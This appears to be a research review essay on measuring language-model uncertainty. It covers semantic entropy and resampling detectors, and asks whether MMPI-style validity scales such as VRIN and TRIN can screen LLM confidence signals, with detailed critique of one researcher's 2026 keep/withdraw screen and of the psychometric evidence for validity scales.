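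The type of question matters at least as much as the model. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.79 and 0.85 on TriviaQA with three small models, but only 0.61 to 0.71 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores for Llama 3.2 3B of 0.88 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on life-science questions and 0.69 on medical ones. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports a semantic entropy AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, on questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly a quarter of the time.

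Some evaluations are even less favorable. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.64, and semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what the method predicts. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.60 and the best imitation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.82 in its best run. A buyer can't assume that 0.79 will hold for their own use, though proponents of resampling can say that these results come from small models or unusual benchmarks.

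The same model and question set can give very different results. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, also tested Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, in a compressed form suitable for laptops, and got 0.69 for semantic entropy instead of 0.88. A method that only measured word overlap between answers scored 0.84. With a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first at 0.89. The data are too thin to support the paper's conclusion that rankings of detectors don't carry over from one model to another. Llama answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, and semantic entropy's score for Llama could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.86. The same Llama model got 64% of answers right in the other evaluation, compared with 6% here, so the prompts or the grading probably differed a great deal.

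### Temperature, number of samples and sameness

Temperature changes the entropy directly. Suppose each of the three tokens in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, is a complete answer. The model's true entropy is then 0.90 nats at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.04 at 2, so a cutoff chosen at one temperature is wrong at another. The AUROC may change much less, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a higher temperature tends to raise them all. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

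Taking more samples makes a different answer more likely to turn up. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five samples will all agree on it and an 11% chance that ten will. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, the chances are 95% and 90%, so doubling the samples hardly helps.

A small sample also underestimates how widely a model's guesses vary. If a model chose evenly among 365 birthdays, its true entropy would be 5.90 nats, but the entropy measured from ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a correction for the answers that a small sample misses. The correction is more useful for ranking questions on which the samples show only two or three answers than for flagging the birthday question, where ten different dates would already be suspicious.

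Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's passage-level scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, cite earlier work in which the gains leveled off after three to five samples.

It can be hard to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

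Another approach, which takes less computation, is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close the lists are. But "born in 1961" and "born in 1967" have very similar embeddings, although they contradict each other. In the comparison by Wang and Zhang, four methods that used degrees of entailment or contradiction averaged about 0.78, and two that used embeddings averaged 0.77. Semantic entropy also uses entailment but scored slightly below both embedding methods. This may be because it sorts answers into strict groups. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways (such as 4-1 or 3-1-1), so if the method just counts answers, many questions get the same score.

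Once the answers are in groups, the choice of formula matters little. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes two of the simplest, which are the number of groups and the share of answers outside the largest group. For the 7-2-1 split these are 3 and 0.3. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares entropy with the size of the largest group when models write commands for other software. With ten samples and eight models, both had an average AUROC of 0.73 on simple tasks. Grouping the commands by their structure instead of their exact text raised both to 0.75, but the gain was well within the margin of error.

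### What it costs

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires eleven answers instead of one. Sorting the samples takes a further 18 entailment judgments if they all agree, and up to 90 if they all differ. A small model can make these judgments with little computation. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate version needs more. The passages in its test had eight sentences on average, so checking one against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to a language model, on top of generating the samples. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the inference version as the practical choice.

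Checking long texts with semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. To check biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 factual claims, generated six questions for each claim, and had GPT-4 answer each question three times, for a total of 2,700 answers.

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, so each sample takes more computation. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per attempt at a question.

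Some alternatives need less computation. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) estimate reliability from a single answer, but their method needs access to the model's internal state and a larger model for calibration. Wang and Zhang had models list several candidate answers with a probability for each. The probabilities from a single reply gave an average AUROC of 0.77, about the same as semantic entropy with five samples. Resampling still helped, as averaging the probabilities over five replies raised the AUROC to 0.83.

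### Resampling as an inconsistency index

Supporters of resampling can reply that they don't need to borrow from psychometrics because they already have an inconsistency index like VRIN. Ten samples form 45 pairs of answers, almost as many as the 50 item pairs in the older version of the adolescent VRIN. If the answers split 7-2-1, 22 pairs agree and 23 don't, so a VRIN-style score would be 23 out of 45. Engineers already use a version of this score. Xue and colleagues show that many resampling detectors start from the same table of pairwise entailment judgments and differ only in the formula they apply to it. One formula, which just averages the disagreement over all the pairs, was consistently among the better ones.

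Resampling has an advantage over VRIN, whose paired items are never perfect synonyms. A resampled question is always identical, so a real difference in meaning between two answers can't come from its wording. But the 45 pairs come from only ten answers, so they contain less information than 50 separate pairs would. A model that repeats a wrong answer also still scores 0.

On this view, better grouping or a few more samples would be an easier improvement than writing and testing new kinds of questions. Xue and colleagues give a reason to doubt that much improvement is left. They trained a neural network on answers labeled right or wrong to learn the best way to predict errors from the table of pairwise judgments. The best existing formulas did almost as well. A better judge of sameness could still help, because it would change the table, but a better formula probably wouldn't.

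New information did help. When Xue and colleagues also compared the model's answers with those of a second model, the AUROC rose by up to about 0.1. This worked even when the second model was weaker. However, using a 70-billion-parameter model to check a 7-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation. The researchers therefore consulted the second model only when the first one's samples neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed, which kept 95% of the benefit while avoiding 14% to 28% of the calls.

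The model's stated confidence is another source of new information, and it takes less computation to get. Del and colleagues gave three reasoning models 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice, and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and used the plain average of agreement and confidence as a combined score. The table shows the AUROCs.

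| Subject | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Confidence, 1 sample | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

More samples improved agreement, and the gains had not stopped at eight. But two samples with confidence ratings beat eight without them in all three subject areas, at about a quarter of the cost. The exceptions include law, where the models' confidence was barely informative, with an AUROC of 0.574 from one sample. There the combined score from two samples was 0.654, slightly below the 0.668 from agreement alone across eight.

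## The case for screening a model before trusting its confidence

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless, as it was for law questions in the tests by Del and colleagues. Engineers need a way to discover such failures before they rely on that confidence. Psychologists routinely check a personality test's validity scales before reading any other score. The most literal way to borrow this routine is to give a language model the MMPI.

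### Giving the MMPI to a chatbot

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Speed asked the model to pretend that it was not an AI and typed in the test's statements one at a time, which took more than three and a half hours. At item 489, about drugs and alcohol, the model refused to keep pretending, so Speed skipped the item and finished the test in a new conversation.

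GPT-3.5 had an ordinary VRIN score of 61, but its TRIN score was 120, far above the 80 at which a profile becomes invalid. It had answered "true" to 77% of the statements, a pattern that TRIN is designed to detect and VRIN misses.

Speed interpreted the profile anyway, partly because the ordinary VRIN score suggested that the model wasn't answering at random. The clinical scales pointed to severe mental illness, with scores of 96 for schizophrenia and 85 for hypomania. But when Pitta replaced adolescents' answers with "true", their scores also rose to levels that suggest serious distress, so GPT-3.5's apparent illness may be largely a by-product of agreeing with the test's statements. Speed tried to repeat the test six weeks later, but the model would no longer pretend, so there is only one profile.

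In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the MMPI-2 to many more models and did act on the validity scales. Each model read a short description of an invented person, then completed a sentence saying whether a statement was true or false of that person. The researchers excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered affirmatively 96% of the time, which triggered TRIN.

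For the other models, they compared VRIN with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the items on one scale agree. Most models had an alpha of around 0.8, similar to people's. Models with VRIN scores above 80 gave untrustworthy results, and alpha seemed to start falling at a VRIN of about 60. This only weakly supports VRIN, because alpha also measures consistency, so the two should agree.

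The paper's tables contain better evidence, because they still include Falcon-7B Instruct. The researchers added sentences to the descriptions that made the invented person more or less anxious, cynical and so on, and counted how often the test scores moved in the right direction. Falcon-7B Instruct's scores did so 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The other 28 models in the table ranged from 69% to 91%. So the model that TRIN flagged was also the one whose answers depended least on what it had read, although a model that agrees with nearly everything has scores that can't change much.

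Validity scales can therefore pick out some models whose questionnaires mean nothing. Few people need a chatbot's depression score, though.

### Keep or withdraw

Many people rely on models' confidence, including through systems that withhold an answer when the model is unsure or pass the question to another model or a person. In April 2026 Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, proposed screening these confidence signals before trusting them, as psychologists screen responses to a personality questionnaire.

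Cacioli argues that personality tests and models' confidence judgments produce data with the same structure, without claiming that models have personalities or feel doubt. A person filling in the MMPI and a model judging its own answers both give one of two responses to each item on a long list. In both cases, a general habit of responding can hide anything the responses would have revealed about the items, making scores computed from them meaningless. In people the cause may be boredom or a wish to look ill, and in models it is presumably their training, but the statistical check doesn't depend on the cause. Cacioli compares this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers and which works for any detector.

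*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the data, which came from 20 models that each answered 524 items. The items fall into six tracks, covering learning, knowledge of one's own accuracy, social understanding, attention, executive function and planning. In one item, the model had to pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being correct.

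From these responses Cacioli calculated six indices, named after MMPI scales.

| Index | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| L | wrong answers kept ÷ all wrong answers | The model stands by its errors |
| K | wrong answers bet on ÷ all wrong answers | The model bets on its errors |
| F | share of answers withdrawn on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | The model withdraws what nearly all others keep |
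| Fp | right answers withdrawn ÷ all right answers | The model withdraws good answers |
| RBS | Fp − (1 − L) | Above 0, the model withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones |
| TRIN | the larger of answers kept and answers withdrawn ÷ all answers | The model nearly always responds the same way |

Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 items right, then keeps 405 of the right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. L, the share of wrong answers it keeps, is 30/50, or 0.6. Fp, the share of right answers it withdraws, is 45/450, or 0.1. RBS is Fp minus the share of wrong answers it withdraws, which is 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3. The negative value means the model withdraws wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, as it should. TRIN, the share of all answers it keeps, is 435/500, or 0.87.

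In the April version, a model was invalid if L reached 0.95, F or Fp reached 0.50, or RBS was above 0. Each remaining model got a warning if any of its indices was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the remaining models. Four models were invalid, two got a warning and 14 were valid.

### Made-up respondents

Cacioli tested the rules on eight invented models with known habits, much as researchers filled MMPI answer sheets with random responses. The table shows the average values each habit should produce. The last column gives results for simulated models with 40 errors in 500 items, using a stricter rule that *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) introduced in November.

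| Habit | L | Fp | RBS | April verdict | Share valid in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | Invalid | 0% |
| Withdraws everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | Invalid | 0% |
| Keeps a random 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Invalid | 2% |
| Keeps a random 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Valid | 3% |
| Keeps right answers, withdraws wrong ones | 0 | 0 | −1 | Valid | 100% |
| Keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Valid | 100% |
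| Withdraws mostly right answers (two versions in April, one in November) | high | high | above 0 | Invalid | 0% |

The fourth row shows a serious failure. A model that keeps a random 80% of its answers gives no information about which ones are right, yet it passed the screen, and Cacioli counted this as the correct result. The April rules looked for extreme habits, and keeping 80% of answers at random isn't extreme enough to trigger them. The MMPI uses its VRIN scale to detect random responding, but the screen had no equivalent.

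Under the November rule, a model is valid only if RBS is below zero by more than chance would explain. This fixes the problem, but some models with weak but real information now fail. A simulated model that kept 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones passed 77% of the time with 40 errors and 99% of the time with 150.

The new condition also adds a direct test of whether a model is more likely to be right on the answers it keeps. Cacioli acknowledges that the screen can't detect anything this test would miss. The screen still helps distinguish between kinds of failure. A model that keeps every answer might do better with a differently worded question, whereas one that responds at random may have no useful confidence signal.

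### The follow-up test and its correction

A screen is more useful if its results predict something. In another April paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) scored each response's confidence from 0 (withdraw, no bet) to 3 (keep and bet) and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

By then a revised version of the screen rated 14 models valid, three invalid and three indeterminate. The valid models had an average AUROC of 0.624, and the invalid ones 0.357, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, accounted for most of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.031, as if it kept its wrong answers and withdrew its correct ones. Without it, the invalid models averaged 0.520.

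DeepSeek-R1's result came from a data-processing error. Models could decline questions in the planning track, and DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of 72. The software recorded each refusal as "keep" and "bet" and then marked it wrong, so the 71 refusals counted as confident mistakes. On the other five tracks, the model made six errors in 452 items. Cacioli found the problem and withdrew the result.

The April paper already contained a clue, because its printed counts don't add up. For DeepSeek-R1, Cacioli listed 77 "keep, bet" responses, 171 "withdraw, bet" responses and none without a bet, for a total of 248, although the model answered 524 items. For Claude Haiku 4.5, he listed 355 "keep, bet" responses and none in any other category.

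The corrected counts for DeepSeek-R1 on the five remaining tracks do add up to 452:

| | Bet | No bet |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 6 | 18 |
| Withdraw | 171 | 257 |

The 77 in the original were these six plus the 71 refusals. DeepSeek-R1 declined to bet on 275 of the 452, but the zeros hid every response without a bet, and Cacioli had concluded from them that the model bet on everything. Haiku's zeros must be wrong too, since its corrected rates imply that it withdrew 106 answers on those five tracks.

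*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of 33 models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100, contained a similar error. When the software couldn't find a rating in a model's reply, it filled in 50. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 replies from one OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, which made the model's confidence seem almost worthless, with an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800.

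Psychologists might have caught both errors by counting skipped questions, one of their oldest checks and part of the early MMPI. The corrected screen first removes and counts missing responses.

Even without the faulty data, the follow-up test could not have shown much, because apart from adding the bets, it measured the same responses in nearly the same way as the screen. If a model can only keep or withdraw, the AUROC equals (1 − RBS)/2, so the RBS of −0.3 in the earlier example gives an AUROC of 0.65. Cacioli now calls the comparison "close to circular" and reports the corrected averages only as description. They are 0.644 for valid models, 0.532 for indeterminate ones and 0.319 for DeepSeek-R1. No independent test has yet shown that passing the screen predicts anything else.

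### What the corrected screen finds

On the five remaining tracks, 15 models are valid, four are indeterminate and one is invalid. DeepSeek-R1 is invalid because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Two of the indeterminate models exceed the limit of 0.95 for L, but they made so few errors that this could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 errors, and Qwen3 80B Thinking kept 26 of its 27. The other two are Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. Neither keeps nor withdraws answers at an extreme rate, but whether they withdraw an answer has no detectable link to whether it is wrong.

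More accurate models are harder to screen because they make fewer errors. The screen needs at least 35 errors to establish that a model stands by nearly all of them, and 139 if L is exactly 0.95. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35. When Cacioli repeated the screening on random halves of the items, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. An engineer with a few hundred test questions will often get no firm answer, especially for the most accurate models.

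A greater problem appears when the same models express their confidence in another way. The study that used confidence ratings from 0 to 100 also tested all 20 models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table compares eight of them.

| Model | L | Fp | Keep/withdraw verdict | AUROC of 0–100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | too few errors | 0.946 | Invalid | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.958 | 0.040 | Indeterminate | 0.765 |
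| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.963 | 0.007 | Indeterminate | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.909 | 0.028 | Indeterminate | 0.731 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.517 | 0.378 | Indeterminate | 0.582 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.404 | 0.193 | Valid | 0.767 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.446 | 0.289 | Valid | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.594 | 0.299 | Valid | 0.498 |

DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen but gave informative ratings, while the two Gemma models passed but gave ratings no better than guessing. Across all 20 models, how well withdrawals tracked errors was practically unrelated to how well ratings tracked them (a rank correlation of −0.07).

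When the 20 models rated their confidence on another sample of MMLU questions, the AUROCs from the two samples correlated at 0.88, so noise in the ratings alone doesn't explain the lack of a relationship. A result can carry over to similar questions in the same format, even though it doesn't carry over to a different format and set of tasks.

Results also depend on the subject. Averaged over the 33 models, the ratings were most informative for professional subjects such as law and medicine, at 0.750, and least for formal reasoning, at 0.655. Del and colleagues found nearly the opposite with three reasoning models, whose confidence was more informative in mathematics than in law. Engineers should therefore screen the model they plan to use, with the wording they plan to use, on the kind of question it will get.

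### Did DeepSeek-R1 misunderstand the question?

DeepSeek-R1 answered 446 of 452 items correctly but withdrew 422 of those answers. In April, Cacioli suggested that the model's long reasoning raises so many doubts that it withdraws answers as a rule. Qwen3 80B Thinking also reasons at length, but it kept nearly all of its answers.

DeepSeek-R1 may have interpreted "withdraw" to mean something else. On 37% of its right answers, it withdrew the answer and also bet that it was correct, which makes little sense if withdrawing an answer means doubting it. The published sample items present the choice as "KEEP or WITHDRAW?" with no explanation of what a model gains or loses by either.

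The planning track makes general caution a likelier explanation than a misunderstanding. DeepSeek-R1 declined almost every time there, even though declining earned only a quarter of the credit for a right answer. A model that is nearly always right lowers its score by doing this, and the word "decline" is harder to misread than "withdraw".

The software may also have misread the model's replies. In the MMLU study, it sometimes took DeepSeek-R1's confidence rating from the reasoning instead of the final answer, which changed the rating on 82 items. If it did the same here, it could have picked up "withdraw" from reasoning that only compared the options. Cacioli's published data don't include the models' replies on these five tracks, so nobody else can check.

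TRIN's method would help here. An engineer could ask the model in one conversation whether to keep an answer and in another whether to discard it. A cautious model would answer "no" and "yes", while a model confused by the wording, or one that preferred one reply, would probably contradict itself. Cacioli did not try this.

### Seven models that all failed

The result that looks strongest for the screen comes from *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli asked seven small models 524 trivia questions each and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered the prediction that at least four models would be invalid, and all seven were. On average, the models gave a rating of 95 or more on 92% of their answers, and two never gave a rating below 50.

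The screen needs two categories, so Cacioli counted every rating of 50 or more as high confidence, and this choice largely determined the result. If a model rated every right answer 95 and every wrong answer 90, its ratings would separate right from wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But at a cutoff of 50, every answer would count as high confidence, so L would be 1 and the model would be classed as invalid, while at a cutoff of 92 it would pass with a perfect score.

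The seven models' ratings did contain some information, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, but the models failed a test of whether an engineer could use 50 as the cutoff. Larger models fail that test too. Cacioli found 24 of the 33 models in the MMLU study invalid at a cutoff of 50, but 28 or 29 valid at cutoffs between 90 and 95. The November paper therefore recommends choosing one cutoff in advance, preferably the one the finished system will use.

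Passing near the top of the scale doesn't mean much either. Gemma 3 12B is valid at a cutoff of 95, but its AUROC is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right. In the printed instructions, Cacioli tells the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but doesn't tell them to answer the question, which may explain the low scores. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence about whether words work better than numbers.

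### Policies or self-reports?

Sceptics can object that none of this is self-report. On this view, a model that replies "keep" is following a rule it learned in training, so "validity" is the wrong word, and the 20 models have 20 different policies.

Cacioli accepts that the replies are policies but argues that the screen doesn't need them to be anything more. A policy of keeping 99% of answers, right or wrong, is useless to anyone who wants to know which answers to trust. A random number generator that printed "keep" 95% of the time would be just as useless. The screen tests only whether the replies carry information about correctness, which can be checked from the data without assuming anything about the model's mind.

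This is a good argument for checking confidence signals before using them, but a weaker one for borrowing from clinical psychology, because engineers could have arrived at the same check without it. For a keep/withdraw signal, L is a false-positive rate, and RBS is the negative of Youden's J, a diagnostic-test statistic from 1950. Cacioli says that the screen contains no new statistics.

The results also fit the sceptics' description better. If the verdicts reflected a general response style, like a person's habit of agreeing with everything, a model that failed with one kind of confidence question should tend to fail with another. Instead, the correlation was near zero, which is unsurprising if each format triggers its own learned rule. The different tasks could also explain it, since no model answered the same items in both formats.

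### How much of this is a validity scale?

The MMPI's validity scales need no answer key, but the AI counterparts of L, K, Fp and RBS all do. Engineers can therefore use these checks only on test questions with known answers, as in an ordinary test of whether a model's confidence is accurate, and must assume the results hold for questions whose answers they don't know.

F is the exception because it uses a comparison group's responses in place of an answer key. Like the MMPI scale of the same name, it counts responses that are rare in that group. Across the 20 models, F correlated with Fp at 0.98. Engineers might therefore be able to detect excessive withdrawal without knowing any right answers, although DeepSeek-R1's extreme scores probably account for much of the correlation. Cacioli now uses F only descriptively because it requires data from many other models.

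The screen's TRIN index has little in common with the MMPI's, because it uses no pairs of opposite statements. It measures only how often a model gives its most common response. If a model gets 96% of its answers right, keeps those and withdraws the rest, it has perfect judgment and a TRIN of 0.96. Eight of the 20 models scored 0.95 or more, and five of those eight were valid, so a high score counts only as a warning.

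None of the six indices counts contradictions between paired items, the feature that made VRIN worth borrowing. The closest measure is a separate count of how often a model withdraws an answer but still bets on it. Among correct answers, the rate was 37% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for Gemma 3 1B and 3% for GPT-5.4 nano. This count needs no answer key, but the verdicts don't use it, and Gemma 3 1B is rated valid despite its 17% rate.

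The screen also classifies each model as a whole, so it can't flag a particular wrong answer. The learning track included six items designed to mislead. Cacioli reports that 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong and chose to keep and bet on every one of those answers. At least 12 of those 17 models pass the corrected screen.

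## The case against carrying validity scales over to language models

Cacioli's screen uses the names of MMPI scales but not the item pairs that VRIN and TRIN depend on. An engineer could write such pairs for language models and set a cutoff for the number of contradictions. Sceptics could object that validity scales may help psychologists less than their long use suggests, and that scales built from people's answers may not mean the same thing when a language model answers.

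### Do validity scales improve predictions?

Psychologists can often detect people who have been told to answer carelessly, as Goldammer and colleagues did with conscripts and online workers. But psychologists normally use personality tests to predict outcomes such as job performance or a diagnosis, and detecting bad answers is useful only if it improves those predictions. In *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance* (2010), McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues searched for studies that had tested whether it does. They found only 41 among about 4,000 candidates, according to *Response bias* (2010), a post on a forensic psychology blog.

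They looked for two kinds of effect. A bias score is a moderator if the test predicts worse for people with a high bias score. Researchers check for this by fitting an equation with a product term:

outcome = a + b × test + c × bias + d × (test × bias)

The slope relating test score to outcome is then b + d × bias. Suppose b is 0.5, d is −0.02 and the bias score counts contradictions on 50 item pairs. The slope is 0.4 for a careful person with 5 contradictions and zero for someone who answers by coin flip and has 25, so the second person's test score does not predict the outcome. Checking whether the slope changes with the bias score is the natural test for VRIN.

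A suppressor instead corrects for bias in another score. Some people play down their problems, which lowers their test scores without making the scores random. A measure of defensiveness can show how much to correct these scores, even if defensiveness has no relation to the outcome. The MMPI's K correction works this way, adding part of a defensiveness score to several clinical scales. If the test correlates with the outcome at r and with the bias score at s, and the bias score doesn't correlate with the outcome, then using both scores gives a correlation with the outcome of r/√(1 − s²). With r at 0.40 and s at 0.50, the correlation rises to 0.46.

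McGrath and colleagues found enough studies to reach a conclusion in only two areas, personality assessment and the workplace, and support for bias indicators was weak in both. They found too few studies to reach a conclusion about emotional disorders, disability claims or forensic cases. According to the blog post, none of the 41 studies came from a real child custody or criminal court case. The post also reports that false alarms from these indicators have excluded qualified minority candidates from jobs, because they tend to score higher on scales for overly favorable self-presentation.

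### Careless answers are a separate question

Most of this dispute is about people who make themselves look better or worse than they are. An inconsistency index is meant to detect careless answers instead, and McGrath and colleagues were less negative on that subject. They noted evidence that random or careless answers may distort results, but warned that this evidence came from a small set of studies.

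Careless answers can strengthen correlations as well as weaken them. Bowling and colleagues cite the McGrath review for the weakening effect and three studies in which careless answers inflated correlations. Suppose careful employees average 6 out of 7 on both job satisfaction and trust in their manager, careless ones average 4 on both, and the two ratings are unrelated within each group. If 10% of the employees are careless and each group's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the whole sample will show a correlation of 0.26 caused entirely by carelessness. Removing the careless employees would correctly eliminate it, so a validity scale can work as intended and still lower a correlation.

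Direct tests of inconsistency scales have given mixed results. When psychologists grouped 132 students by how inconsistently they answered the NEO-PI-R, a common personality questionnaire, the most inconsistent group's scores were as stable over one to two weeks as everyone else's and agreed equally well with another personality measure. The same was true of 109 students who described friends or relatives. People can apparently have good reasons for giving answers that look contradictory.

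The Psychopathic Personality Inventory–Revised has a 40-pair inconsistency scale, which psychologists tried on two online samples of 583 and 454 students. They correlated three of the inventory's scores with scores from a related questionnaire. Among students the scale flagged, the correlations were lower in five of six comparisons, but only two differences were statistically significant. A scale of bizarre statements did better, with significant differences in five of the six. Students who finished about 290 questions in under 15 minutes, too fast to have read them properly, scored higher than other students on the bizarre statements but no higher on inconsistency.

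*Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reports slightly more favorable evidence for screening in general. In four groups of about 270 people, conscientiousness correlated with grades at between 0.18 and 0.23. Thorough screening for carelessness cut the groups to about 200 each. The correlation rose in three of them, to between 0.25 and 0.32, and fell to 0.13 in the fourth. The average gain was small and could be due to chance.

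### The replies to McGrath

In a 2011 reply, Rohling and six colleagues argued that the review had missed at least five studies in which bias indicators did moderate predictions. They also objected that it grouped people who hide problems with people who exaggerate them, although evidence about one group is of little use for judging the other. McGrath, Kim and Hough published a response titled "Our main conclusion stands".

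Leslie Morey, who wrote the Personality Assessment Inventory and so has a stake in its validity scales, replied in 2012 that the review's criteria made a positive result very unlikely. Morey reanalyzed the only forensic study among the 41, on inmate misconduct, and concluded that it supported the scales. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, a talk on the dispute, Morey also pointed to the limitations of testing for moderators in field studies.

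Suppose a test correlates with an outcome at 0.40 among careful people and at zero among careless ones, who make up 10% of the sample. Even if an index identified every careless person correctly, a study of 200 people would find a significant difference between the two groups' correlations only about 39% of the time. A study of 1,000 would find it about 98% of the time. Many small studies could therefore miss a real effect. But screening may still achieve little overall, since removing all the careless people in this example would raise the correlation only from about 0.36 to 0.40.

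*Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* describes a real case of this kind. In a large multinational sample, a scale measuring how much people play down childhood trauma moderated the link between trauma scores and other measures. The effect was small, which the researchers think is why some earlier studies missed it. They also found no clear cutoff between valid and invalid answers.

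Other psychologists responded to McGrath's challenge using the records of 2,275 people in disability litigation. About a quarter scored above the recommended cutoffs on several MMPI scales for exaggeration. This group scored higher on all the test's restructured clinical scales, and many of those scores correlated more weakly with outside measures such as a depression questionnaire. This is good evidence that exaggeration scales identify people whose clinical scores are less informative. However, the outside measures were also self-reports, which the same people could exaggerate, and the comparison did not test inconsistency scales.

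So the first objection weakens the case for copying VRIN but doesn't defeat it. Inconsistency scales find some people whose answers are worthless, but nobody has shown that they reliably improve predictions. One of McGrath's possible explanations for the poor results is that biased answers may be too rare or too common for indicators to help. That could matter less for AI, because a model's wrong answers are often neither, and engineers can choose questions hard enough to produce plenty of them.

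### How models react to wording

Even a scale that worked perfectly on people could fail on models. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. They set the temperature to 0 so that changes in the answers would come from changes in the prompt. Some models were extremely sensitive to formatting. Adding a single space after a colon cut the share of usable answers from Falcon-7B from 100% to zero.

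For the 15 models that usually gave a usable answer, the researchers also changed the content of the prompts. They swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", replaced them with "True" and "False", and reversed the meaning of the statement, either with a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it. The table shows the results that four simple ways of answering would produce on two of these checks.

| Way of answering | Same answer after the options swap places | Opposite answer after the statement is reversed |
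|---|---|---|
| Responds to the content | 100% | 100% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the first option | 0% | 0% |

Most models gave the same answer more than 70% of the time when the options swapped places. They did much worse when the statement was reversed, and 10 of the 15 did about as well as random answering or worse. Every model did worse with a rephrased statement than with an inserted "not". Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL reached 60% on all the content checks.

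Opposite-meaning pairs exposed a problem in BLOOMZ-1B1, although a sceptic can conclude that they are useless for models that contradict themselves on half of them. BLOOMZ-1B1 looked consistent when the answer labels changed, and only the reversed statements showed that it was probably giving the same answer to everything. TRIN detects this pattern in people in the same way, and Shu and colleagues themselves recommend giving a model negated versions of each item before drawing conclusions about its personality.

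These models are old, and apart from the two GPT models none had more than 13 billion parameters. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 13 models, most of them newer, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and ran each test five times. They also gave the original and reworded questionnaires to 150 Americans, since people don't answer reworded items identically either.

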